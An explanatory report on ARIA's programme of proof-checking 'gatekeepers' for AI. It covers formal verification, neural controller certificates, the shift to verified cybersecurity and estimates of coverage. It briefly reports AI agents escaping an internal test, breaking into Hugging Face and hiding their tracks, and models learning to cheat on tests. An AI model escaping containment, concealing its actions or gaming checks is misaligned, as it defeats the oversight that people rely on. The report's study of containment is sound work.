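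| ARIA's first thesis | All superhuman AI | Parties to a worldwide agreement | Until defences are ready, in less than 15 years | Yes |
| Tegmark and Omohundro | All programs on powerful chips, and dangerous machines | The hardware | No end date | Yes |

The first thesis is therefore one of the more demanding positions. It would keep a superhuman AI tutor behind a gatekeeper until the defences were ready, but would not require a gatekeeper for a DNA synthesiser that runs on ordinary software. Tegmark and Omohundro would require proofs for both, permanently. The threshold in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* might exempt the tutor if it posed little risk. Under Dalrymple's 2026 plan, neither would need a proof, although the tutor would probably have a misuse filter.

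## What makes it hard to extend gatekeepers to new domains?

Most of these proposals need someone to supply a world model, a specification and a proof for every new kind of task. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody will manage this soon for the most dangerous uses of AI. He was criticising Tegmark and Omohundro's plan and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Supporters of the approach, including Ammann, have answered many of his points and conceded others.

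### Proofs about models, not about the world

When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers had used a tool called PropCheck to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make the rover fail. They had not proved that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor in the computer would not cause a failure. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate only from 50 per cent to about 40.

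He expects a worse gap for the threats that worry people most. He argues that to prove a DNA sequence is harmless, engineers would have to simulate years of its effects on a whole human body. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. The starting data would be just as hard to collect. A map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain would need more than a million petabytes.

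Supporters reply that a world model can be sound without being exact. A sound model allows for everything that could happen, even if it also allows for much that could not. In the earlier example of the vaccine lorry, engineers had measured the container's insulation as 40, which gave the vaccine 4 hours 43 minutes before it became too warm. If they know only that the true figure is at least 30, they can use 30, which gives 3 hours 32 minutes. With a cold store three hours away, the lorry can still wait half an hour for a road to reopen, and the proof holds for every container with insulation of at least 30.

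However, the allowed time falls quickly as uncertainty about the insulation grows. If the insulation could be as low as 20, the model allows only 2 hours 21 minutes, so the verifier would never let the lorry be three hours from a cold store. The distributor can't use the model, even though it is still sound.

For viruses, supporters suggest a narrower check. Engineers would model how each protein the virus makes interacts with the proteins on the surface of human cells, and reject any sequence that might help the virus enter the cells, though this would also block some useful gene therapies. In a similar objection to Dickson's essay, one reader pointed out that Tegmark and Omohundro had asked only for machines that cannot make certain pathogens.

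This reply shows that not every guarantee needs a complete simulation, but it is much less convincing about DNA in general. A sequence can also do harm without a virus, for example if someone inserts it directly into a cell. Supporters admit that their full scheme is beyond current science. They recommend gatekeepers for fields with solid science and no chaotic behaviour, which is close to what Dalrymple's criteria already required.

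### What a proof used to cost

Software avoids most of these modelling problems, but even there proofs once took an enormous amount of work. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what all the other programs may do). *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) gives its size as about 10,000 lines of code, and the proof that it works correctly ran to 480,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, proving it correct took 11, and the proof tools took another nine. If the effort grew only in proportion to size, a program of a million lines would need 1,100 person-years of proof. A 2006 estimate put the number of experts in such methods worldwide at fewer than 5,000.

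CompCert, a program that translates C code into machine instructions, took only three person-years in total. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. First, a translation is correct if the output behaves as the original program does, whereas nobody can define a correct microkernel so briefly. Second, CompCert works in more than ten separate stages, which its author could prove correct one at a time, but the parts of a microkernel depend on each other too closely for that.

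HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, tested whether such proofs would stop real attackers. It first gave professional hackers six weeks with each of its vehicles and all the documents and source code. They took over a small quadcopter in mid-air by telling it to ignore its operator, crashing the operator's computer and sending their own commands.

Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved, among other things, that it would discard any message without the right credentials. The hackers had another six weeks and could not get in.

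The second round included Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. Its engineers put unverified software in one compartment of the computer and critical software in another, and used seL4 to keep them apart. This time the hackers started with full control of the unverified compartment, but they could not break out of it or disturb either aircraft. In one test they attacked from on board the quadcopter as it flew, which wrecked its camera software but did not affect the flight controls. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

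In the final round, researchers added a verified "geofence", a monitor that overrides any command that would take the helicopter outside a permitted area. It kept the helicopter inside that area even when a maintenance worker had loaded hostile software or a camera had come with some preinstalled. The geofence is close to a gatekeeper's run-time check, and it shows that a small verified part can limit what a much larger unverified part can do.

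Nobody proved that the helicopter wouldn't crash, and the tests excluded attacks on the hardware. Dickson's final objection applies to such attacks. He expects that it will take intensive and continual inspections to show that a proof matches the machine in use. He is largely right about this, and supporters accept that people would still have to trust the hardware even with cryptographic checks.

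### AI makes proofs cheaper

A gatekeeper's proofs no longer have to come from scarce human experts. In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) trained small neural networks to serve as proof certificates for computer chip designs and used a conventional solver to check them. On 194 standard problems, their method completed 11 per cent more tasks than the leading commercial tool at every time limit under five hours.

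*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes similar progress with software. AutoVerus (2025) learned from its own filtered proofs about Rust programs and was 3.6 times as accurate as GPT-4o working without examples. VeriStruct (2026) verified nearly all the functions in 11 data-structure modules, such as hash maps and linked lists. 3DGen turned the written descriptions of 20 standard network formats into formal ones. From these, a verified tool generated the code that reads incoming messages, in which attackers often exploit mistakes.

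By late 2026 AI systems had also produced computer-checked proofs of major mathematical results. If a theorem is clearly stated, difficulty finding a proof is now much less likely to stop a project.

Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs, but doubted that it would soon help with the earlier steps, modelling and specification. He thought major help there would require superintelligence, which would be too late. Supporters answer that AI assistants can already draft formal models for people to audit, much as they draft code. That is plausible where the knowledge is written down, but drafting helps less where records are missing, as HASH found in the drug industry.

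If AI had cut the proof of the seL4 kernel from 11 person-years to 0.1, the total for the kernel would have fallen from 13 person-years to 2.1. Nearly all the remaining effort would have been outside the proof, so further improvements in proof search could have saved at most another 0.1 person-years.

### Stating what people want

AI can now prove that a program meets a specification, but the specification may not be what the user meant. Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, gives the example of removing duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One reading keeps a single copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4. Another drops every number that appears more than once and returns 1, 3, 4. An AI could write a correct program and a valid proof for either reading, and the checker would accept both. Lahiri writes that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

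Experts miss such gaps too. Reviewers labelled as "strong" an AI-written specification for finding the elements that two lists share. The specification required only that everything in the answer appear in both lists, with no repeats. An empty answer always meets that requirement, even when the lists are identical. The same gap lets a controller pass a safety specification by doing nothing.

An automated test caught the error by replacing correct answers with wrong ones and counting how many the specification rejected. This works for lists because people can supply examples with known correct answers. For a national grid, there are few examples of the rare failures that matter most, and people may disagree about the correct answer.

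Users can settle some ambiguities if software asks them good questions. TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri helped develop, generates several programs from one request, finds an input for which their results differ and asks the user which result is correct. In a small study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent. A similar tool could ask a hospital whether a lorry should divert to save its vaccine if that leaves a clinic without doses today. But most successes so far involve short, self-contained functions. General AI agents are a harder case because they interpret vague instructions in changing surroundings, and *Agents as Software* (2026) describes their programming as "only partially specified".

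Dickson's hardest case is a chatbot that must not spread misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead when somebody posts it out of context, and the chatbot's makers can't know where its answers will end up. Supporters concede this case because they consider natural language too open for a formal definition of safety. They say the same of tasks that depend on what particular individuals will do.

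For machines, they suggest listing conditions the system must not enter, such as a voltage above 105 per cent of normal, instead of defining harm in general. This answers the objection where engineers already work to such limits, but not for an AI tutor or companion, for which no such list exists.

### Certifying a neural controller

A grid or a factory also needs a proof about the neural network that controls it. The usual certificate for stability is a Lyapunov function, which works like a measure of energy. It is zero at the system's intended resting state, positive everywhere else, and never rises as the system moves. For a marble in a bowl, energy itself is such a function, since friction reduces it until the marble settles at the bottom. Engineers can train a second neural network to act as the Lyapunov function, but they must then prove that it meets these conditions at every point,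 not just those they sampled.

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) does this by dividing the range of possible states into regions where the function has a constant slope. Checking each region is much easier than checking the whole range at once. When a region fails the check, the software uses the failure as a new training example and tries again.

| System | Quantities that describe its state | Neural controller | Time to find and prove a certificate |
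|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum balanced upright | 2 | 12 neurons | 11 seconds |
| Robot arm with two joints | 4 | 256 neurons | 53 minutes |
| Epidemic spreading among ten groups | 10 | None | 77 seconds |

The arm's proof covers only positions within 22.5 degrees of rest, with similarly small limits on speed. Even so, the three rival methods either ran out of time or produced no valid certificate. Yarbrough and colleagues also proved that checking such a certificate is co-NP-complete, so the time every known method takes can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

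Other recent systems are about as small. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) found valid certificates for systems with random disturbances in three to five dimensions, where an earlier method found none. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists the test problems for that year's contest between verification tools. The networks for control certificates had between 275 and about 4,000 parameters, and between two and six inputs. A set of test problems on avoiding aircraft collisions used networks with 13,000 parameters and five inputs.

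The contest included far larger networks, but the questions about them were easier. One image classifier had 138 million parameters, and the tools had to show only that small changes to particular pictures would not alter its answer. The power-grid networks had up to 680,000 parameters and 402 inputs. For these, the tools had to check whether the network's proposed settings stayed close enough to the grid's limits when demand varied slightly from a known pattern. Neither task requires a proof about how a system will behave over time.

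If a simple verifier divides the range of each quantity into ten steps, each added dimension multiplies the number of boxes to check by ten. The robot arm has 10,000 boxes, the epidemic has 10 billion, and GradMAP's local grid of 1,000 devices, with just one quantity each, has a 1 followed by 1,000 zeros. Better methods avoid checking most of the boxes, but *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) still calls very large networked systems "a fundamental challenge". *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) tackles power grids with more than 200 units, but relies on tests because formal verification takes so much computation at that size. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) points out that most methods of this kind also assume that engineers know the system's equations completely.

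Engineers can sometimes prove a weaker guarantee instead. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) trains networks to keep the worst possible violation small and then proves a limit on its size. GradMAP's voltage peaked just under 106 per cent, so engineers cannot prove that it stays within 105, but they might be able to prove that it never passes 107. The operator would then have to decide whether 107 was acceptable.

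Another option is to verify the certificate only for the states the system could soon reach. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that does this as the system runs. The monitor doesn't need access to the controller's internals, so the controller can be of any size. The neural networks that steered Mehmood and colleagues' simulated F-16s had no proof of their own either. As with any run-time check, though, the system needs a safe state to retreat to.

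### Building large proofs from small ones

For big systems with no simple fallback, the best hope is to prove each part separately. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compositionally Verifiable Vector Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stability Analysis*, verifying connected systems that standard solvers could not handle whole. Circular reasoning between parts, such as the grid and the cold store, remains a problem.

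*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) gives general rules for when such guarantees fit together. Each part has a safety condition, an assumption about what it receives from the other parts, and a guarantee about what it sends them. What a part sends at any moment must depend only on its state at that moment, which avoids circular reasoning between the parts' assumptions and guarantees.

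Suppose that whenever its stock is cold, the store keeps its electricity use below an agreed limit, and the stock stays cold for another hour if the grid supplies power. Whenever the grid is stable, it supplies power, and it stays stable for another hour if the store keeps to its limit. If the stock is cold and the grid is stable at noon, the store is guaranteed to keep to its limit and the grid is guaranteed to supply power, so both parts are still safe at one o'clock. The same argument applies to each later hour. Engineers have to prove only that the system starts in a safe state and that every assumption follows from the other parts' guarantees.

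Capucci and Myers cover several kinds of model, including differential equations and processes with random events, so their rules for combining proofs could suit the shared modelling language ARIA is funding. The work is abstract mathematics, and they leave practical software for later. Somebody also has to find guarantees that are compatible with each other. If the cold store can tolerate a power cut of up to two hours, but the grid operator can guarantee only that power will return within three, no rule can combine those guarantees into a proof that the cold store is safe.

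Gatekeepers are also hard to extend because small risks add up across devices. If a system of 1,000 devices must keep its daily risk below 1 in 10,000, each device may have to keep its own below 1 in 10 million. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) derived a tighter bound, partly to ease this problem when they joined several neural controllers. They tested the result on a simulated building with nine rooms, which is far smaller than a national grid.

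### Paying for a guarantee

Even where a gatekeeper is feasible, AI that uses one has to compete with AI that doesn't. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the AI researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds welcomed AI-built verified tools but called it "uncompetitive" to use them instead of generally capable AI. A company that waits for a world model and a certificate may lose customers to one that doesn't wait.

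Verified software need not run much slower than unverified software. Passing a message took 227 processor cycles in the verified kernel seL4, about 10 per cent more than the 206 in a comparable unverified kernel. The bigger problem is usually that verified systems take longer to build and often lack features. Fisher and colleagues thought that full proofs might always be too expensive for some industries, such as online entertainment, unless regulators, insurers or the courts required them.

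A company may decide against a gatekeeper if others bear most of the losses from failures. Suppose a gatekeeper costs a grid company £2 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a £500 million blackout by one percentage point. It saves £5 million a year on average, so the country should want it. But if the company would bear only a fifth of the losses, it would save only £1 million a year and will choose the cheaper AI without a gatekeeper. DARPA hoped to change these incentives through military contracts that require proofs, after which suppliers could reuse their skills on pacemakers and insulin pumps.

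Dalrymple's choice of high-trust industries avoids this competition, but only while operators stay cautious. If ordinary AI builds a good record in control rooms, fewer operators will pay extra for a proof.

### Domains that are getting easier

Software, chip designs and network protocols have gained most from AI because their rules are already formal and proof, which used to take most of the effort, is quickly getting easier. ARIA's later move towards cybersecurity follows the same logic. Within software, gatekeepers are easiest to extend to programs whose purpose can be stated in a few lines, such as CompCert, or to small components that protect everything around them, such as seL4.

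Gatekeepers are also becoming easier to extend to single machines with well-understood physics and a safe fallback, though more slowly. A gatekeeper for a battery, a drone or a refrigerated lorry needs only a modest model of the machine, and a run-time check can avoid the difficulty of certifying a large neural network. Each new type of machine still needs measurements and an agreed limit on risk.

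Extending gatekeepers to national grids and whole supply chains depends on progress in combining proofs about their parts. The individual parts are within reach, but nobody has yet shown a certified neural controller working near the scale of the whole system. These domains may become much easier to add if theorists' rules for combining proofs become working tools and the owners of different parts agree to give each other guarantees.

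Gatekeepers have made little progress in medicine and biology, beyond a few narrow checks, and in nearly all services that work through conversation. A faster theorem prover doesn't help a tutoring company that can't write down what would count as harming a pupil.

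## Why did ARIA stop relying on an agreement about gatekeepers?

AI improved faster in 2025 than Dalrymple had planned for. This made proofs easier to produce, but it undermined the case for his machine learning area and left rivals less time to reach an agreement.

In an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple said that each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected. He now thought commercial models would soon acquire many of the skills the planned £18 million non-profit was supposed to develop. He told colleagues he would probably reject every applicant. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed, and the money went to tooling.

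ARIA gave a further reason on its programme page when it dropped the call for physical applications. The original plan had allowed for a world in which companies did not openly release AI with dangerous uses, and people got its benefits through finished products with guarantees. ARIA now considers that hypothesis false. A grid company that can already rent a very capable general model has less reason to wait for a guaranteed controller. Criminals can also rent such a model, and a proof about the grid company's controller does not prevent them from misusing it.

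Ammann gave the diplomatic reason in May 2026, writing in the second thesis that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". She doesn't explain what changed, and the interview she refers readers to doesn't cover international agreement.

Timing was probably one reason. Dalrymple's plan had to get from demonstration to agreement before anyone released unrestricted superhuman AI. Faster AI progress brought that release closer but did not speed up the diplomacy.

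ARIA itself also made consensus harder to reach by cancelling the second phase of the physical applications, which were supposed to convince rivals that gated AI was worth having.

### From gated agents to verified products

| | First thesis (2024) | Second thesis (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Use superhuman AI only through gatekeepers until defences are ready | Make society more resilient by using AI to build verified systems |
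| First domain | Physical operations, such as grid balancing | Cybersecurity |
| What people verify | A trained controller, or each of its actions, against a world model | Software at first, then hardware, control systems and scientific models |
| Who uses the tools | Specialists and the AI of one secure non-profit | Fleets of AI agents from any developer, with small human teams in charge |
| Value of a mature application | Billions of pounds | Hundreds of millions of pounds a year |
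| How wider impact follows | Demonstration, scientific consensus, worldwide agreement | People adopt the products, reuse the tools and raise their expectations |

The main change is in what the proof is about. In the November interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent messages over dedicated wires, but some of those connections now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them.

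Suppose a control room sends commands to an electricity substation, and AI agents write a firewall for the connection. Its specification requires it to block any message without valid credentials from an approved device. The agents also prove that the firewall meets this specification, and a small checker confirms the proof. Unless someone breaks the cryptography, the firewall will block forged commands from anyone, including an AI far more capable than the agents that wrote it.

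The proof covers only the firewall. The agents can move on to other work without a proof or anyone's permission, and the plan places no limits on other people's AI. The firewall would also deliver a disastrous command from an approved control room, because it checks who sent a message, not what the message would do to the grid. A gatekeeper with a world model of the grid would check that effect.

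In return, ARIA gets a safeguard that doesn't depend on an agreement. A country that protects its own substations benefits whatever its rivals do, but it is still exposed to dangers that don't come through its computer networks, such as an engineered pathogen from a laboratory abroad.

Ammann wants to redesign the proof tools to suit this plan. Today's tools were designed for people, who work slowly and mostly with text files. In her design, each agent would have its own copy of the shared models and proofs, try an approach on its own branch and merge the parts that worked. The database could reject any new theorem that lacked a valid proof, so one agent's error could not spread to the others as an established result. People would concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, and software would point out edge cases and hidden assumptions to them.

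The agents still have to be reasonably cooperative. A checker can't make an unwilling AI look for a proof, and it won't detect a gap in the specification that the AI suggested and could exploit. Ammann lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain steerable through 2030.

### Scope and scale

Ammann describes the programme's growth in two directions, scope and scale. Scope is the range of systems that people can model and verify. Scale is how close the verified result is to real use, from an isolated lemma to a large codebase that engineers maintain while attackers try to break it.

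A system can be advanced in scope but not in practical use, or the reverse. The neural network that balances a pendulum goes well beyond ordinary software in scope because it involves continuous motion and a learned controller, but it is a toy example. The seL4 microkernel involves no physics or learned parts, but it has flown in a helicopter. A gatekeeper for a national grid would have to be advanced in both scope and practical use.

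Ammann gives a newer example in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, her 2026 letter to members of the Society for Technological Advancement. A team used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, into the programming language Lean, and then proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. The example scores well on scale because zlib is real software, but its scope is narrow. The proven property is also modest, since a program that left every file at its original size could satisfy it.

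The second thesis starts with cybersecurity and extends to concurrent and distributed software, in which several programs run at once. Two programs of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and a proof has to cover all of them. The thesis then moves to proofs about code together with the chip it runs on, because a correct program can still leak secrets through faulty hardware. Embedded systems, such as the controller inside a medical device, must also meet strict deadlines.

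Energy, transport and supply chains come last, since they also involve weather, machinery and human behaviour. Ammann still names grid balancing, supply chain management and clinical trial design as uses worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, but the programme may end before it reaches them. She asks whether to open another applications call in 2027, which would give any team funded then less than a year before the programme closed.

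She treats scientific modelling separately. Nobody can prove that a climate or epidemic model is correct, so the proofs would be about consistency. They might show, for example, that the parts of an epidemic model don't make conflicting assumptions about whether schools are open.

### Three routes to impact

Ammann expects the most measurable benefits to come directly from verified products that ARIA has paid for. The utility that installs the firewall is safer, and its engineers can compare the new system with the old one.

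She expects the largest benefits to come later, when companies and researchers use the open-source tools to verify systems the programme never considered. Dalrymple thinks AI companies will help, because they need hard new tasks for training. A model that learns to write code by passing tests may learn to cheat on them. A proof checker is much harder to fool, because it accepts only code proven correct in every case. Better-trained models would then make the tools more useful.

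The remaining route is persuasion, which Ammann calls "discursive impact". Working examples could change what engineers, regulators and standards bodies believe is achievable. This is the only part of the first thesis's scientific consensus that remains. The earlier plan needed that consensus to reach its final aim, but the firewall would protect a substation even if nobody else changed their mind.

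### Why cybersecurity came first

In 2024 Dalrymple left software out because the AI community already believed that people could verify it. Ammann accepts that they can, but asks whether AI can make verification easy enough for ordinary use, since it still requires specialists after decades of successful projects.

ARIA's call for proposals, published on 20 May 2026, cites Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues' 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. Off-the-shelf models produced code with a valid proof for 82 per cent of the tasks in the Dafny language, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. The benchmark gave the models the specifications, so it did not test whether AI can write good ones.

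The need was also urgent. According to the call, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Claude Mythos Preview found one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix bugs, but attackers can still exploit a bug until the fix is installed. Ammann points out that defenders have to install each fix, often on old systems that can't be switched off.

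ARIA argues that proof could reverse the attackers' advantage. Suppose a network has 100 entry points, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of an exploitable bug. The chance that an attacker finds at least one way in is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

If patching halves the risk at every entry point, the attacker's chance of getting in falls to 39 per cent. If proofs eliminate the bugs at 90 entry points and leave the other ten unchanged, it falls to about 10 per cent.

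This applies only to what ARIA calls "pure cyber", meaning attacks that send a machine data that makes its code misbehave. It excludes stolen passwords, badly configured systems, tampering with suppliers and physical eavesdropping on a chip. ARIA attributes 30–40 per cent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks to pure cyber. It uses a European Commission estimate of £5 trillion for the 2020 total, so the pure cyber share would be £1.5–2 trillion. ARIA values a robust solution at a trillion pounds a year or more, which is optimistic because some attackers who could no longer break the code would turn to phishing.

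Events since May have supported the choice of domain. In December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network the UK AI Security Institute had built to test hacking skills. The British government has also put much more money into the problem than ARIA has. Stan (2026) reported in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* that the government had put £130 million into AI cyber defence.

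### What the £20 million call pays for

ARIA set aside £20 million, well above the £13 million or so it had planned for physical applications.

| | Building teams | Attacking team |
|---|---|---|
| Planned number | 3–6 | 1 |
| Money | About £2.5–3.5 million each | About £2–3 million |
| Task | Build security software and prove its key properties | Try to break every team's system in each cycle |
| Output | Working software, specifications and proofs | Reports with reproducible evidence of any successful attack |

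The work runs in eight-week cycles. A building team has six weeks to write and verify a component. The attackers can watch throughout and then get one week to break it. In the last week, the builders study the attackers' report and agree on a new target with ARIA, usually a harder one if AI has improved.

Independent attackers are necessary because a proof can be valid while its specification or assumptions are wrong. This could happen with one of ARIA's example targets, which involves WireGuard, a widely used method for making encrypted connections. Many organisations use WireGuard to link their computers into a private network. A building team could verify the software that decides which devices may connect to which others. If an employee loses a laptop and the company withdraws its access, the proof would show that the software never again instructs other machines to accept that laptop.

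The proof would assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that the company's list of identities is correct. An attacker who persuaded the help desk to register his laptop under an employee's name would get in without violating any proved property.

Another example is SSH, the standard way for administrators to log in to a remote server. A team might first verify the code that reads incoming data and checks who is logging in. It could then add the code that runs several sessions over one connection, and finally deliver a complete replacement for existing SSH servers. Each stage moves further along Ammann's scale axis and is useful even if the next one fails.

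ARIA wants teams of two to four people and allows up to £200,000 of computing per cycle on average. Allowing for the planned breaks, about seven cycles would fit between September 2026 and November 2027. Computing could therefore cost £1.4 million, nearly half of a £3 million award.

Teams own the software they build but must publish all their specifications and proofs. If a team has taken no steps towards real use within a year of finishing, ARIA can transfer the commercial rights or require the team to release the software openly. Ammann has good reason to press for real use, since a verified firewall only protects systems if someone installs it.

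The first deadline was 1 July 2026, and work was due to start on 1 September. By the autumn ARIA was funding eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. If all eight were building teams on the lowest planned award, they would use up the £20 million and leave nothing for the attackers, so ARIA probably made some smaller awards, counted the attackers among the eight or added money.

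ARIA also kept the call open. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a second round that closed on 31 October, with answers due on 30 November. In November, ARIA's funding page had no confirmed dates for the next round, and ARIA promised there to announce successful teams in the coming months. No results from the attacking team are known so far.

### Was the diplomatic judgement right?

Britain, which pays for the programme, has not made gatekeepers or any other safety measure compulsory for frontier AI. Rough (2026) writes in *AI safety*, a briefing for members of Parliament, that the Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation" of the companies that develop the most powerful models. By October 2026 the government had not introduced such a law. It had gained powers to make rules on AI safety, mainly about illegal AI-generated content, but had not used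 them. It relied on international summits and on the AI Security Institute, which tests models before and after their release.

If the programme's home country has no binding rule, a worldwide one looks unlikely by the time Dalrymple needed it. But some kind of restraint became more likely after Ammann published her thesis. In September, the heads of several leading companies backed a slowdown, and Rough describes discussions between governments and major developers about slowing AI development and setting global safety standards.

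None of this amounts to support for gatekeepers, because governments can slow development by limiting computing power or delaying releases without requiring a proof. Ammann's judgement about the agreement Dalrymple wanted therefore looks right, though a successful slowdown could make that agreement more realistic again by giving researchers more time to build gatekeepers and diplomats more time to negotiate.

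### Approving a model and gating its actions

Governments that want more control over AI can build on the testing they already do by requiring a satisfactory result before release. This would be compulsory, like the agreement in the first thesis, but it would control something different.

A regulator who approves a release makes one decision about a general model, based mostly on tests. The model can then do anything its users ask and its developer allows. A gatekeeper decides on each task or action separately, based on a proof.

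Suppose testers give a model 10,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. They can be 95 per cent confident that it would comply with fewer than about 3 in 10,000 similar requests. If users make a million such requests a day, the model could still give nearly 300 harmful answers daily. A gatekeeper on a grid battery would check every command that could affect the battery, but it would have no effect on those answers.

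Approval is much easier to extend to new uses, because the regulator doesn't need a world model for each industry. One refusal can also keep a dangerous model away from every user at once. But approval comes too late for anything that happens during development. Rough recounts that in the summer of 2026, agents running on an OpenAI model escaped from an internal test, reached the internet, broke into the machine learning company Hugging Face and took steps to hide what they had done. A rule about release would not have applied, because the agents were still being tested inside OpenAI.

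A check on their actions might have stopped them, and ARIA's new plan is closest to the old one in its work on such checks. A project on containing AI agents could produce a verified sandbox, a closed environment that provably allows only certain connections to the outside. Like a gatekeeper, it would limit what an AI can do while the AI is running. It would also be far easier to build than a gatekeeper for a power grid, because its specification is a list of permitted connections and its world model needs to cover little more than the behaviour of a computer. But it would check only where a message was going, so an agent with permission to email a supplier could still send a fraudulent order.

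## How much activity would gatekeepers end up governing?

Neither of ARIA's theses sets a target for the share of the economy that gatekeepers should govern, so the estimates here are inferred from official British statistics and from assumptions about how much work AI does and how much of that work engineers could safeguard with a proof. They cover three cases: voluntary use in a few industries, standard practice across critical infrastructure, and the first thesis's restriction on all superhuman AI.

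### A small gain from a large system

ARIA chooses applications by their benefit. Dalrymple's test is a benefit of billions of pounds in total, and Ammann's is hundreds of millions a year. The two are roughly the same, because at the discount rate in Dalrymple's game, saving £500 million a year for 20 years is worth about £6 billion today.

Neither figure is large compared with a national economy. Economists measure an industry's size by its gross value added, which is the value of what it produces minus the goods and services it uses up. The ONS, Britain's official statistics office, put the total for all industries at £2,497 billion in 2023. Ten applications that each brought in £500 million a year would add £5 billion, or 0.2 per cent of that total. If all 39 example applications in the second thesis reached £500 million a year, they would add 0.8 per cent.

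But one of those ten applications could be balancing the electricity grid. The energy industries produced 2.7 per cent of Britain's value added in 2025, according to *UK Energy in Brief 2026* (2026), a statistical booklet from the energy department, DESNZ. Electricity accounted for 56 per cent of that, or about 1.5 per cent of the economy. That share of the 2023 total is £38 billion, about 75 times the £500 million saving. The saving can be a small fraction of the activity governed, just as a better thermostat may cut a heating bill by only a few per cent while controlling all the heat.

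A planning tool could influence even more money. Ammann's applications include certified decision support, in which an AI's recommendations come with checkable guarantees and people make the decision. Energy companies made 9.8 per cent of all investment in Britain in 2025. They invested £31.6 billion, about three-quarters of it in electricity. A tool for planning new power lines could shape much of that spending. Engineers could still reject its plans, so the gatekeeper would govern the tool's recommendations, not the spending.

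### How big are the industries?

Official figures give the size of the energy industries directly. Estimating the size of the other infrastructure industries requires assumptions, because ONS's ten broad groups combine them with other activities. Transport, distribution, hotels and restaurants form one group, which makes up 16.1 per cent of the economy. Health, government and education form another, which makes up 18.9 per cent.

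| Industry | Share of UK value added | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, including electricity | 2.7% | Official figure for 2025 |
| Water, sewerage and waste | 1% | Assumption |
| Transport and storage | 4% | Assumption |
| Telecommunications | 1.5% | Assumption |
| Health and social care | 8% | Assumption |
| Total | About 17% | |

These shares can change even if gatekeepers do the same work. The energy industries made up 10.4 per cent of the economy in 1982, when North Sea oil and gas were worth far more. A gatekeeper at every energy company would therefore have covered almost four times as much of the economy then as in 2025.

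The share of activity that gatekeepers would govern also depends on how activity is measured. In its analysis of the 2026 national accounts, ONS (2026) puts manufacturing at 8.6 per cent of value added in 2024 but 13.1 per cent of total output, which also counts the materials that manufacturers buy. Measuring by output would make gatekeepers in factories look about 50 per cent more important. Value added avoids double counting, such as counting steel at the steelworks and again as part of a car.

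### Estimates for the three cases

The simplest starting point is to assume that AI does the same share of the work in every industry. The share of AI use that gatekeepers govern then depends only on which industries use them and how much of those industries' AI work they can check.

An electricity company might use AI to run its network, send bills and answer complaints, but engineers could plausibly write a world model only for running the network. The estimates assume that such a model is plausible for half the AI work in energy, water, transport and telecommunications, but for only a quarter in health, because much of the work there involves conversation or unsettled biology.

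Suppose operators adopt gatekeepers voluntarily in electricity, telecommunications, and the making and distribution of medicines. If medicines account for 1 per cent of the economy, the three industries make up 4 per cent. A gatekeeper could check half of their AI work, so if half the operators chose to use one, about 1 per cent of all AI use would go through a gatekeeper.

**Standard practice in infrastructure.** In this scenario, every operator in the table uses gatekeepers wherever they are feasible. Energy, water, transport and telecommunications make up 9.2 per cent of the economy. Gatekeepers cover half of that, or 4.6 per cent, and a quarter of health adds 2 percentage points. The gated share of AI use is then nearly 7 per cent.

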